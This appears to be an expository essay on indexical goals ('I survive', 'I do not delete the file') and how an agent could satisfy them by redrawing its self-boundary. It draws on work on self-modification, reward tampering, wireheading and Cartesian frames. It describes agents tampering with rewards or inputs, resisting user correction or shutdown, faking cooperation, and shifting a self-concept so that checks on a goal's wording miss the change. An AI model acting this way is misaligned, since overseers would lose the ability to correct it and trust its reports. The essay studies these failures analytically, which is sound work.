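# Goals about "I", "my" and "now": how an agent can meet them by redrawing the boundary of itself

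## Goals that mention "I", "my" or "now"

An indexical goal is one whose content depends on who holds it or when they hold it. Examples are "I survive", "my reward is high" and "I do no harm now". The name comes from the study of language, where an indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, and where and when they say it. The holder can be a person or a computer program. Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" for anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal.

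The standard account of indexicals, words such as "I" and "now", comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. As Roberts (2020) explains in *Character study*, each indexical has a fixed rule, its "character", that determines what the word refers to in a given situation of speech. "I" refers to the speaker, and "now" refers to the time of speaking. So "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Roberts thinks this account leaves out the fact that people who use a first-person word are talking about themselves *as* themselves, not just about somebody who happens to be them.

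Anyone who can read the disk can check whether the goal "the file is kept" has been met, and the answer is the same for everybody. Whether "I do not delete the file" has been met depends on whose goal it is. If two clerks, Ann and Bo, both hold this second goal and Ann wipes the file, Ann has failed and Bo has not. If lightning destroys the disk, neither has failed. The two goals also call for different conduct. A clerk who wants the file kept has a reason to lock the door against Ann, but a clerk who only wants not to delete it himself does not.

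The goals "someone like me survives" and "I survive" differ in a similar way. The "me" in "someone like me" only specifies a pattern, so one could replace it with a description, such as "someone with these memories, these habits, and so on". A good enough double would satisfy that goal whatever happened to the person who holds it. It is much harder to say whether the double would also satisfy "I survive", because that depends on what counts as "I".

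### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gives the best-known argument that replacing "I" with a name or description can change what a sentence expresses. He recalls following a trail of sugar up one supermarket aisle and back down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Then he realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

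At that moment Perry came to believe "I am making a mess." He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief doesn't explain why he stopped when he did. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry," which uses "I" again. Perry remarks that announcing that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it just as well, provided he also believed that he was de Gaulle.

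A more detailed description doesn't help. If Perry thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he still has to believe that he is that philosopher before he will stop his cart. The description may also be wrong. If he has forgotten that he shaved and went to the A & P, his belief about the bearded philosopher is false, while "I am making a mess" is true. Seeing the right man doesn't help either. Perry imagines that he sees himself in mirrors at the ends of the counter, doesn't realize who it is, points and says "he is making a mess". His belief is true and about himself, but it makes him push the cart faster.

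"Now" works the same way. A professor who wants to be on time knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

Perry argues that we should separate the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, and each will look in his own cart, but each believes that a different person is making the mess. The same distinction applies to goals. Two agents who each want "I survive" are in the same state, but each wants a different individual to survive.

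David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about the world they live in. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so what they lack must be something other than a fact about the world. Lewis applies the same point to desire. Suppose both gods find the world very good and want exactly this world, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want more than before, even though there is no further fact about the world for him to want.

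One possible reply is that there are two worlds, alike in every quality but with the gods swapped, and that the ignorant god does not know which world is his. Lewis answers that even if the god knew he lived in this world and not the swapped one, he still would not know which of its two mountains he was sitting on.

### Doubts about the "I"

Examples like these have convinced many philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *Self-Locating Beliefs*, but not all. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) restate an objection from their book *The Inessential Indexical*. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will escape if he ducks under the table. So François ducks, and the explanation doesn't use "I". To explain why François moves and not somebody else with the same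 beliefs about him, they describe an "action inventory" model. An agent has intentions about all sorts of people, keeps matching them against the acts it is able to perform, and acts only where there is a match. They offer this as one way action could work, not as a theory of how people do act. The review of *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their verdict that the case of the gods is "just another instance of Frege's puzzle", the old observation that people can believe something of a man under one description and not under another. In an example of Perry's, Patrick can think the dean wise without thinking Frank's neighbour wise, even if the dean is Frank's neighbour.

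José Luis Bermúdez replies that a man could have every belief and desire in the François story and still sit there, because he thinks he is somebody else. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, finds this unpersuasive. Some actions seem explicable without mentioning the self, as when Herman shuts a door because he wants Nora to be safe. A sceptic can also hold, with Ruth Millikan, that "I" expresses a private inner name and not an indexical. Morgan thinks "now" is different. A name can keep referring to the same person each time she uses it, but whatever "now" expresses has to refer to 3 p.m. at 3 p.m. and to 8 p.m. at 8 p.m., which makes it an indexical. Someone who wants to attend the 3 p.m. meeting won't act on that wish while she thinks it is still two o'clock. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he had in mind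 in 1979.

Morgan's argument about "now" looks hard to answer. The dispute over "I" is still open, but it matters less here than one might expect, because it is about what it takes to explain an action. Suppose Cappelen and Dever are right and François's goal is only that François not be shot. That goal is clear while there is one François. If a machine made a second François with the same memories and name, somebody would have to say whether the goal was about one of them, and which one, or about both. Morgan observes that an agent spans many times but does not span many agents, which is less obvious for an agent that can be copied.

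### Worlds, centres and boundaries

An ordinary goal can easily be written as a utility function u(w), which gives each world w a number, higher for worlds the agent prefers. A world is a complete way things could go, past and future included. For the goal "the file is kept", u(w) is 1 in worlds where the file survives and 0 in the rest.

Specifying a world is not enough to determine whether an indexical goal is met. Lewis adapts an example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat wants to get onto a roof, away from a dog. If a world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws, a description of that world doesn't settle whether it is the one the cat wants or the one it fears. Quine suggested marking a point in the world, inside one of the cats, though he did not stick to this idea. Lewis suggests marking an inhabitant instead. The marked individual and a time together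 form the centre, c, and the indexical utility u(w, c) assigns a number to each pair of a world w and a centre c.

The time is included because some goals are about "now". Lewis was reading graduate applications as he wrote, and he looked forward to sitting by the fire on Wednesday evening with the job done. On Wednesday he would have what he wanted, in the same world but at a later time.

Any ordinary utility, which depends only on the world w, can be written as u(w, c) by giving w the same number at every centre c. But some utilities u(w, c) can't be written as a function of w alone. For example, a god who would rather throw manna than thunderbolts gives a higher number to being the manna god in w than to being the thunderbolt god in w, and a function of w alone gives each world only one number.

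Lewis argues that decision theory needs very little change, as long as probabilities also attach to the pairs. His example is an amnesiac lost in a library. He is either at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library, where it is up, and he knows that another amnesiac is lost in the other building. If both men go down, the same world is good for the man at Stanford and bad for the man in Widener. Let p be the probability he gives to being the man at Stanford, which is about who he is rather than what the world is like. If getting out scores 1 and staying lost scores 0, going down has an expected utility of p and going up has 1 − p, so he should go down if p is more than a half.

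Lewis's centre points to an individual and stops there. It doesn't settle how far the individual extends, and "I do not delete the file" can't get a score without that. Call whatever settles it the boundary rule, B(w, c). Given a world and a centre, it returns the things, acts and outcomes that count as the agent's own. The score then runs through the rule:

u(w, c) = v(w, B(w, c))

Here v computes the score from the world and the list that B returns. For the file, v is 0 if the list contains a deletion of the file and 1 otherwise. The list can change while the rule B stays the same. If a man has his appendix removed, the list of his body parts gets shorter only because the world has changed.

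The boundary question comes up in Cappelen and Dever's own examples. In one, a distracted chief executive named Jeeve Stobs calls out "Beer!" and leaves an assistant to find one and bring it. Cappelen and Dever accept that Stobs acts. In a parallel case, a helpful god moves François under the table, and they wonder in a footnote whether François and the god might be acting together.

### The director and the file

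Suppose an office director follows the rule "I must not delete the file". The director may ask a helper to delete it, and the helper may obey or refuse but never touches the file unasked. If "I" has a narrow boundary, the helper's acts don't count as the director's, but if the boundary is wide, whatever the helper does at the director's request counts as the director's act.

| What happens | "The file is kept" | "I do not delete the file", narrow boundary | "I do not delete the file", wide boundary |
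|---|---|---|---|
| Director asks, helper obeys | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Director asks, helper refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Director does not ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the wide boundary and a helper who obeys, the director's score is 0. He can raise it to 1 by not asking, which changes w, and the file survives. He can also raise it to 1 by adopting the narrow boundary, which changes only B, and the file is still gone. This second option is redrawing the boundary, in this case by narrowing the self. An agent can also widen the self by counting more things as its own, such as the good fortune of a copy.

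World and rule can change together. Write w′ and B′ for the new ones. The total change in the score is then

[v(w′, B(w′, c)) − v(w, B(w, c))] + [v(w′, B′(w′, c)) − v(w′, B(w′, c))]

The left-hand bracket is the change by the old rule, and the right-hand bracket is what the switch of rules adds. Take a director who has a wide boundary and does not ask, and who then adopts the narrow boundary, asks, and gets his deletion. His score was 1 and is still 1. But the left-hand bracket is −1 and the right-hand one is +1, so a steady score has covered up the loss of a file. (In practice a change of rule is itself an event in the world, a rewritten line of code perhaps, and w′ has to include it. Whether an agent would want to make such a change is a separate matter.)

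The wide column matches "the file is kept" in every row, but only because nobody other than the director and the helper could delete the file in this example. If a burglar wiped the disk, the file would be gone and the director would still score 1 on either boundary. He also scores 1 when he asks the helper to delete the file and the helper refuses, which seems generous, since he owes that score entirely to the helper.

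### Copying, delegation and wireheading

Somebody playing a video game has no trouble with B, because he presses buttons and watches a screen, and nothing inside the game is part of him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts him with an agent that lives inside the world it acts on and is made of the same stuff as everything else there. No controller or screen marks where that agent ends.

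Copying means starting a second system with the same program and memory as the first. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same code and past, and point out that a robot may think it controls both robots' actions or only its own, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself.

Delegation means handing a task to something that acts separately. This can be an existing helper or a subagent, which is a system that the agent builds, starts or directs. The helper or subagent need not share the agent's goals. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants money to save the world sets up a subagent that cares only about making money.

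Wireheading means getting a high score by interfering with how the score is produced, instead of achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a program that earns a point for every file it backs up is wireheading if it adds points directly to its own tally. It can do this without changing what it counts as itself.

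## Changing the world or changing what "I" refers to

An agent's view of what "I" covers can change for several reasons, most of which don't involve redrawing the boundary. Each reason changes a different part of the formula u(w, c) = v(w, B(w, c)), which helps to distinguish them.

An agent may also change the score it gives itself because it learns a fact. Suppose the director learns that a job he scheduled last year, and then forgot about, deleted the file overnight. If his rule counts whatever he sets going as his own act, the deletion was his act before he heard about it, so his score was already 0 when he believed it was 1. His information about w has changed, but B has not. A discovery can also raise the score he gives himself, for example if he thought he had deleted the file and learns that a colleague with the same login did it. So a rise in the score an agent gives itself isn't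 enough to show that it has redrawn its boundary.

The reference of "now" is supposed to shift. Suppose a gatekeeper wants the gate to be shut now. His goal is met at noon, when the gate is shut, but not at one o'clock, after somebody has opened it. He still has the same goal, but the time in the centre c has moved on by an hour.

In other cases the goal is undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes agents that define their goals in terms of a model of the world and then replace that model. The old goal may not be well defined in the new model, and the agent has to resolve this before it can make plans. Copying could cause the same problem for a boundary rule. If the director is a program and somebody starts a copy of it, which then deletes the file, a rule about "the director's acts" may not determine whether the deletion goes on the list.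 The agent then has to extend B to cover this case.

Redrawing changes B's answer for a case that B already covered. For example, the director with the wide boundary might decide that from now on his helper's acts don't count as his own. He has learned nothing new, and the old rule was clear about this case.

He may well describe this as a discovery ("the helper was never really part of me"). One way to check is to apply his old rule to everything he now knows. He has discovered something if the old rule gives the new answer, but has switched rules if it gives the opposite one. Another check is whether he would reason the same way when it was to his disadvantage, for example if something the helper did at his request had won a prize.

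### Why redrawing gains nothing

There is a short argument that a rational agent has nothing to gain by redrawing its boundary. It has four premises:

1. The agent ranks its plans by the goal it holds when it chooses.
2. That goal uses the agent's present boundary rule.
3. The present rule gives an answer in every future that the agent is comparing.
4. Adopting a different rule does not change the answers that the present rule gives.

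The agent does not prefer a future that scores well only under a new rule, because that future scores badly under the rule the agent uses when it chooses.

Suppose the director gets 0.7 if his list contains no deletion of the file and another 0.3 if the disk has free space. He has the wide boundary, and the helper obeys. He scores 0.7 if he leaves the file alone and 0.3 if he asks for the deletion. He could also adopt the narrow boundary and then ask. Afterwards he would give himself 1.0, more than for either of the other plans. But he is choosing now, with the wide boundary, and under that boundary this plan also scores 0.3.

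The change in his score has the same two parts as before. Under the old rule, his score falls from 0.7 to 0.3, a change of −0.4, and switching rules adds +0.7. The total is +0.3, but only the −0.4 is relevant to his choice. If he counts the +0.7, he mistakes "I will be satisfied with this" for "this is what I want".

### Three ways to judge a rewritten goal

The best formal support for this argument comes from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from Omohundro's 2008 argument that an intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions work towards it. It then examines when Omohundro's argument holds.

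In their model, the agent does something in the world at each time step and also picks its utility function for the next step. It can pick any function. They deliberately exaggerated what a real agent could do, so that a proof that some agent leaves its goals alone would also cover agents with fewer opportunities to change them.

One example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program types this command depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

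In the formulas below, uₜ is the agent's utility function at time t, when it is choosing. The history hₖ is everything the agent has done and observed up to step k, except any rewriting of itself. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the sums run over all steps k from t onwards. E₀ is the average outcome the agent expects if it assumes that its present way of choosing will not change. E₁ is the average outcome it expects if it takes into account that a rewritten agent will choose differently.

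| Agent | Value it gives to an action | What it does when it can rewrite its utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E₀[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ] | Rewrites it to return the maximum whatever happens |
| Ignorant | E₀[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] | Is indifferent, and may rewrite it by accident |
| Realistic | E₁[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] | Makes only changes that do no harm by the function it started with |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Once it has installed the function that always returns 1, its value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which no plan can exceed. It can then play any chess move without lowering this value. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to keep collecting its score, and people might find it hard to stop the agent.

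The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change how it acts. So it is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself, and it could damage its own circuitry.

The realistic agent uses its present utility function and foresees the consequences. It would work out that a future self with a constant utility function would play worse chess, so it would not type the command.

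Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that the realistic agent does well, because they measure performance by the original utility function and this agent maximises that function. They also prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it actually adopts also acts optimally by the original function. This goes further than an earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), whose agent modifies itself only if that brings a strict improvement, because Everitt and colleagues allow their agent to break ties in any way. They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds even for ignorant agents, so it does not distinguish a safe agent from one that is merely indifferent.

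Real systems are harder to place in these rows. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic agent with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it rewards. A commenter on the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* doubts this. The commenter argues that reinforcement learners already choose by their current estimates of value, and that no familiar algorithm predicts how an action would change its own code and then judges the action by the new code.

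A goal that an agent protects from rewriting is also hard for anyone else to correct. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a small grid world. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function at first rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself on one of the tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both, then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

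The proposed remedy is to replace the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where R is the reward, Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θ is the setting of the reward function. The agent then judges every future state by Θₖ, the setting in force at the time k when it chooses. If such an agent foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though it would stay in charge whatever happened to its reward function, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tile, and it ends up with the diamonds. The short-sightedness that was a danger to the ignorant agent is useful here. Similarly, an agent that never redraws its boundary might resist correction if the boundary was wrong to begin with.

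### From utility functions to the word "I"

The boundary rule B is part of an indexical utility function, so changing B changes the function. On this reading, the results also apply here, and the director can play all three agents.

As a hedonistic agent, he scores the plan of adopting the narrow boundary and then asking for the deletion at 1.0, because by then he will be scoring himself with the narrow rule, so he switches. He could get around any prohibition the same way, by adopting a rule under which no act is ever his. If his goal were "I survive", he could meet it by adopting a rule under which everything is him.

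If he is an ignorant agent, he assumes he will keep leaving the file alone whichever rule he adopts, so he assigns 0.7 to both switching and not switching. If he happens to switch, his later self asks for the deletion, and the result is worth 0.3 by his original rule. If he is a realistic agent, he foresees this and keeps the wide boundary.

Everitt and colleagues' model contains only one agent, with one stream of observations, and whoever acts at the next step is by definition that agent's successor. The theorem can therefore show that the agent will keep a given boundary rule, but not which rule is right.

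Unlike an ordinary goal, an indexical goal can stay the same word for word and still lead a later self to rank the possible worlds differently, because "I" or "now" refers to something different. A reply to the forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example. Somebody is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist expects to be either copy with equal chance, it hopes before the copying that the chooser will pick the two units, since that choice is worth 1 unit to it on average and the alternative is worth half a unit. But the chooser, still an egoist, will take the single unit. So the egoist has a reason to become some other kind of agent before the copying happens.

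This egoist keeps its present boundary rule. The change is better by its present goal under that rule, assuming the rule already counts both copies as future selves, which is open to question. The argument above rules out gains from a new boundary rule, but an agent can still have good reasons to rewrite an indexical goal.

### Where the argument can fail

Copies also cast doubt on the premise that the present rule gives an answer in every future. Suppose two extensions of the director's rule agree about every case so far but disagree about whether a copy's acts are his. His present goal doesn't determine which extension is correct, but if he wants the disk space, he has a motive to pick the one that lets the copy delete the file.

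Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies this sort of bias in agents that are still acquiring their values. He argues that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it is learning others, and these affect how likely it is to manipulate the process. An agent that settles an open case to suit itself overrules no earlier answer, so it is not redrawing its boundary. It hasn't made a plain error either, so the behaviour is hard to object to from the agent's own point of view.

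One remedy is to have the agent settle open cases by a procedure it cannot steer. Armstrong reports that the problem has a full solution for agents that spread their probabilities over several possible utility functions. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the agent treats what the user tells it as evidence about the goal the user had in mind. In the second, the agent works out which goal the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless course of action, and pursues that goal. Similarly, the director could ask what the owner of the file would have said if he had gone straight to her with the question. Neither design is foolproof. An agent might interrogate the user by force to learn its goal faster, and the first design also depends on the designers correctly describing how the user's words relate to the user's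 wishes.

The hedonistic agent denies that plans should be ranked by the goal held at the time of choosing. By its own formula, it makes no mistake when it rewrites itself. If there is a mistake, whoever built the agent made it. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, gives the human example of an implant that would keep a person in permanent ecstasy while still letting them look after their physical needs. Someone who judges by their current goals would refuse it, because they would stop caring about those goals and never achieve them. Someone who adds up all their future rewards would accept. The paper suggests that people may also be tempted because they have discovered new pleasures before, so the idea of a new and easy one already appeals to their current motives.

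An agent can also end up judging its goals by a later version of a concept without anyone choosing this. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a planner whose desires attach to concepts it has learned, such as "candy" or "friendship". A separate, simple process keeps editing those desires to match a reward signal. The planner always acts on its present desires, but it doesn't control what they will be tomorrow. If one of its concepts is "me", that concept could change too. Herd and colleagues call this kind of gradual change "representation drift" and give the example of a learner who comes to count cows as pets. If the director's idea of himself slowly shrank until it left out the helper, the effect on the file would be the same as if he had deliberately redrawn the boundary.

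Herd and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, "representation hacking", and argue that judging every plan by a fixed goal does not address it. They imagine an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating them is easier than looking after real ones. Their argument seems right only for some agents. If the agent's current concept covers only live bunnies, and it uses that concept to judge the plan, it foresees a world without bunnies and rejects the plan. If it instead predicts how it will judge the result afterwards, using the concept it will have by then, it rates the plan highly. And if its current concept is loose enough to include simulated bunnies, the plan satisfies its original goal.

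Suppose the director's goal is "my reward is high", and a supervisor awards the reward after reading the log. The supervisor decides which acts are the director's, so the goal doesn't use the director's own boundary rule. He gains nothing by changing his idea of himself, because the supervisor will still lower his reward for the deletion. He would gain by getting the deletion logged under the helper's name, but that would change the log, which is part of the world.

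The two cases become the same if the agent grades its own work, a situation that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines. The agent's own rule then determines the mark, so if all it wants is a high mark, adopting a more convenient rule serves its current goal. The commenter under *Clarifying wireheading terminology* who doubted that reinforcement learners are hedonistic makes a similar point about tampering in general. An agent judging by its current values, the commenter says, will refuse to tamper only if those values don't already favour tampering.

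**Selfhood that depends on attitudes.** Perhaps what belongs to a person depends partly on what that person identifies with. If so, when the director stops thinking of the helper as an extension of himself, the old rule returns a shorter list. This contradicts the premise that adopting a new view leaves the present rule's answers unchanged. The gain is then real, and it comes from a change in the world, since the director's attitudes are part of w. But if selfhood does not depend on attitudes in this way, he is mistaken about himself, and the deletion is still on his list.

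The theorems do not cover this case, because both papers exclude it by assumption. The 2016 paper requires utility functions to ignore any record of self-modification. In the later paper, Everitt and colleagues require the reward at each step to depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

They also assume that nobody else can react to the agent's reward function. Otherwise, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose the owner of the file hires only directors who answer for their helpers. A director with a narrow boundary might then adopt the wide one to get the job. All four premises can hold here and he still benefits, because the owner hires him when she sees the new rule. He would have benefited just as much by pretending convincingly.

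### Redrawing among the kinds of wireheading

Writers on AI disagree about what "wireheading" covers. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues use it for interfering with evidence or reward from the environment, but not for self-modification. Herd and colleagues use it for an agent that edits its own motives or concepts. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats it as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement instead of exploiting a badly chosen measure. The definition of "reward hacking" is also unsettled, and another forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, sorts published work by the definition it seems to use.

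*Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes four things, all of which can happen in the director's office. Suppose his employer pays him a bonus if the file is in its folder on Friday.

- In specification gaming, he makes the stated measure come out high in a way that its author did not intend. He empties the file and leaves it in the folder.
- In input tampering, he interferes with what the scorer sees. He deletes the file and shows the employer an old screenshot of the folder.
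- In reward function tampering, he changes the rule that turns what the employer sees into a bonus, so that an empty folder earns one too.
- In wireheading in the post's narrow sense, he alters the signal itself and enters the bonus straight into the payroll.

Redrawing the agent's boundary is closest to tampering with the reward function. If the boundary rule is written into the function, redrawing the boundary changes the function. If "I" is a learned concept, the agent can keep the wording of its goal and change only what "I" refers to, which is nearer to the representation hacking that Herd and colleagues describe. Someone who checked only the wording would not notice the change.

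Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, give a longer list of things an agent might tamper with: the reward signal, the reward function, its observations, the process that produces them, its beliefs, and the way it updates those beliefs. They tested the first four in a simulated grid world, where stepping on a blue tile did the tampering. In one version the tile replaced every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned only a short way ahead sometimes missed the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead stepped on it consistently. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami assume that there is an objective fact about which channels carry the agent's actions and observations. They leave aside errors that come from an agent's own "different subjective definitions", which would include redrawing.

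Tampering with observations calls for a separate defence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine four agents that each have access to a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything. The first agent maximises reward, and sets the box to report the highest reward for ever. It does this at the latest when it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the reward it expects without the box. If r is a half, the threshold is two thirds. The second agent pursues a fixed goal, and has the box show that the goal has been achieved. The third wants to predict its observations correctly, and has the box show something predictable. Only the fourth, which wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because it can learn nothing from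 it about the world outside.

The agent with the fixed goal always judges by that goal, yet it uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own result. Their realistic chess player will not rewrite its utility function, but it could still alter the chessboard program to give rewards for games it hasn't won without contradicting the theorem. A director whose goal was "I never see myself delete the file" could meet it by shutting his eyes, without moving his boundary.

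## Cartesian frames and where an agent's boundary lies

The helper falls outside a narrow boundary around the director and inside a wide one. To compare these boundaries, we need to describe both for the same situation, but the standard models of an agent allow only one. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, the agent repeatedly sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent "dualistic", like their video-game player, because it interacts with its world only through fixed channels.

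In a dualistic model, "I" means whatever is on the agent's side of its input and output channels. An agent inside the world has no such channels. The director's output could be the sound of his voice, the email in the helper's inbox or the keys the helper presses, and nothing in the model determines which.

A choice is also hard to define for an agent inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants money and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the five divides zero by zero. Another version of the agent looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would bring nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because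 "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in logic whenever the agent does not take the ten.

### A table of choices

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, takes the ability to choose as given and lets the boundary vary. A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of three things:

C = (A, E, ·)

A is the set of options open to the agent, and E is the set of ways the environment can be. The dot is a function that takes an option a and an environment e and returns a world, a · e. A small frame can be drawn as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each environment and the resulting world in each cell. The name refers to Descartes because each frame separates the agent from its environment. But the same worlds can appear in many frames, each with its own division between agent and environment.

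Garrabrant replaces outputs with facts that the agent can bring about. Let S be a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which the file survives. Then:

- Ensure(C) contains S if there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- Prevent(C) contains S if there is an a in A such that a · e is outside S for every e in E.
- Ctrl(C), the set of controllables, contains S if both Ensure(C) and Prevent(C) contain it.

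An agent can ensure S if some row of the table lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it.

Cartesian frames treat inputs as facts that the agent can make its behavior depend on. The set of observables, Obs(C), contains S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option a that amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". Formally, for every e, a · e must equal a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a₁ · e if it is not.

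In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. If the agent's only options are to carry the umbrella and to leave it at home, it controls whether it has an umbrella but can't observe the weather. If it also has the options "carry the umbrella exactly when it rains" and "carry the umbrella exactly when it is sunny", it can observe the weather. The definition depends on the agent's options, so an agent that sees the rain but can't act on what it sees does not observe the rain in this sense.

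### The file in three frames

The office has three possible worlds. In "deleted", the director asks and the helper obeys. In "refused", the director asks and the helper refuses. In "unasked", the director doesn't ask. The file survives in the last two, so "kept" is the set {refused, unasked}. With the director as the agent, the frame is:

| | Helper would obey | Helper would refuse |
|---|---|---|
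| **Ask** | deleted | refused |
| **Don't ask** | unasked | unasked |

The second row contains only worlds in "kept", so the director can ensure that the file is kept. Neither row contains only worlds in "deleted", so he can't ensure that it is deleted. He does control whether there is a request, because one row contains only worlds with a request and the other only the world without one.

Swapping the rows and columns makes the helper the agent. His "obey" row contains "deleted" and "unasked", and his "refuse" row contains "refused" and "unasked". He can ensure "kept" by refusing, but he can't ensure "deleted" either, because the director might not ask.

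If we treat the two men as one agent, that agent has four options, one for each combination of their choices. Its environment has only one state, because nobody else affects the file. One of the four rows contains only "deleted", so this agent can ensure the deletion.

| Agent | Can ensure "kept" | Can ensure "deleted" | Controls a request | Observes a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
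| Helper | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

So "I have no power to delete the file" is true if "I" means the director or the helper, but false if it means the pair. The same three worlds are possible in each frame, and the same choices lead to them. A penalty on "my power over the file" would therefore depend on which frame its designer used.

The definition of "ensure" is strict. If the helper obeys 999 requests out of 1,000, the director still can't ensure the deletion, because the frame has a column for the helper refusing and doesn't record how likely that column is. Anybody who wanted to protect the file would still worry about the director.

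Control is stricter still. The helper can prevent the deletion and can carry it out if asked, but he controls nothing, because both of his rows contain the world "unasked". In Garrabrant's umbrella example, the agent likewise controls nothing if a meteor might strike before it is born, though it can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

### Moving the boundary

A later paper, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), sets out four operations that turn one frame into another. Two delete part of the table, and the other two move choices across the boundary.

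If A′ is a subset of A, committing to A′ gives the frame (A′, E, ·), which keeps only the rows in A′. A director who commits to not asking keeps only the second row, and can still ensure "kept". If he commits to asking, he is left with the first row, which contains both "deleted" and "refused", so he can no longer ensure that the file survives. Committing never lets an agent ensure anything new, because every remaining row was already there.

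Assuming a subset E′ of E deletes the columns outside E′ and gives the frame (A, E′, ·). If the director assumes that the helper would obey, he has the same two options as before, but the "ask" row contains only "deleted", so he can ensure the deletion. Someone who wants to deny having power over the file therefore has a reason to keep the refusing helper in the table, even if no such helper has ever worked in the building.

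Externalizing moves one of the agent's choices into the environment. Start from the pair, and sort its four options into two groups, one in which the helper would obey and one in which he would refuse. Call this partition P. The new agent's options are all the functions q that pick one option q(p) from each group p. The new frame is

(A/P, P × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (p, e) = q(p) · e

and A/P is the set of those functions. The helper's choice of group now belongs to the environment, and the director's part remains. One might expect to get the director's original table back, but that had two rows and this one has four:

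| | Helper would obey | Helper would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Always ask** | deleted | refused |
| **Never ask** | unasked | unasked |
| **Ask only if he would obey** | deleted | unasked |
| **Ask only if he would refuse** | unasked | refused |

A function can pick "ask" from one group and "don't ask" from the other, so the director's choice can depend on the helper's. He still can't ensure the deletion, because he can't make a reluctant helper obey, but he can now avoid making a request the helper would refuse. To return to the first frame, he also has to commit to the top two rows.

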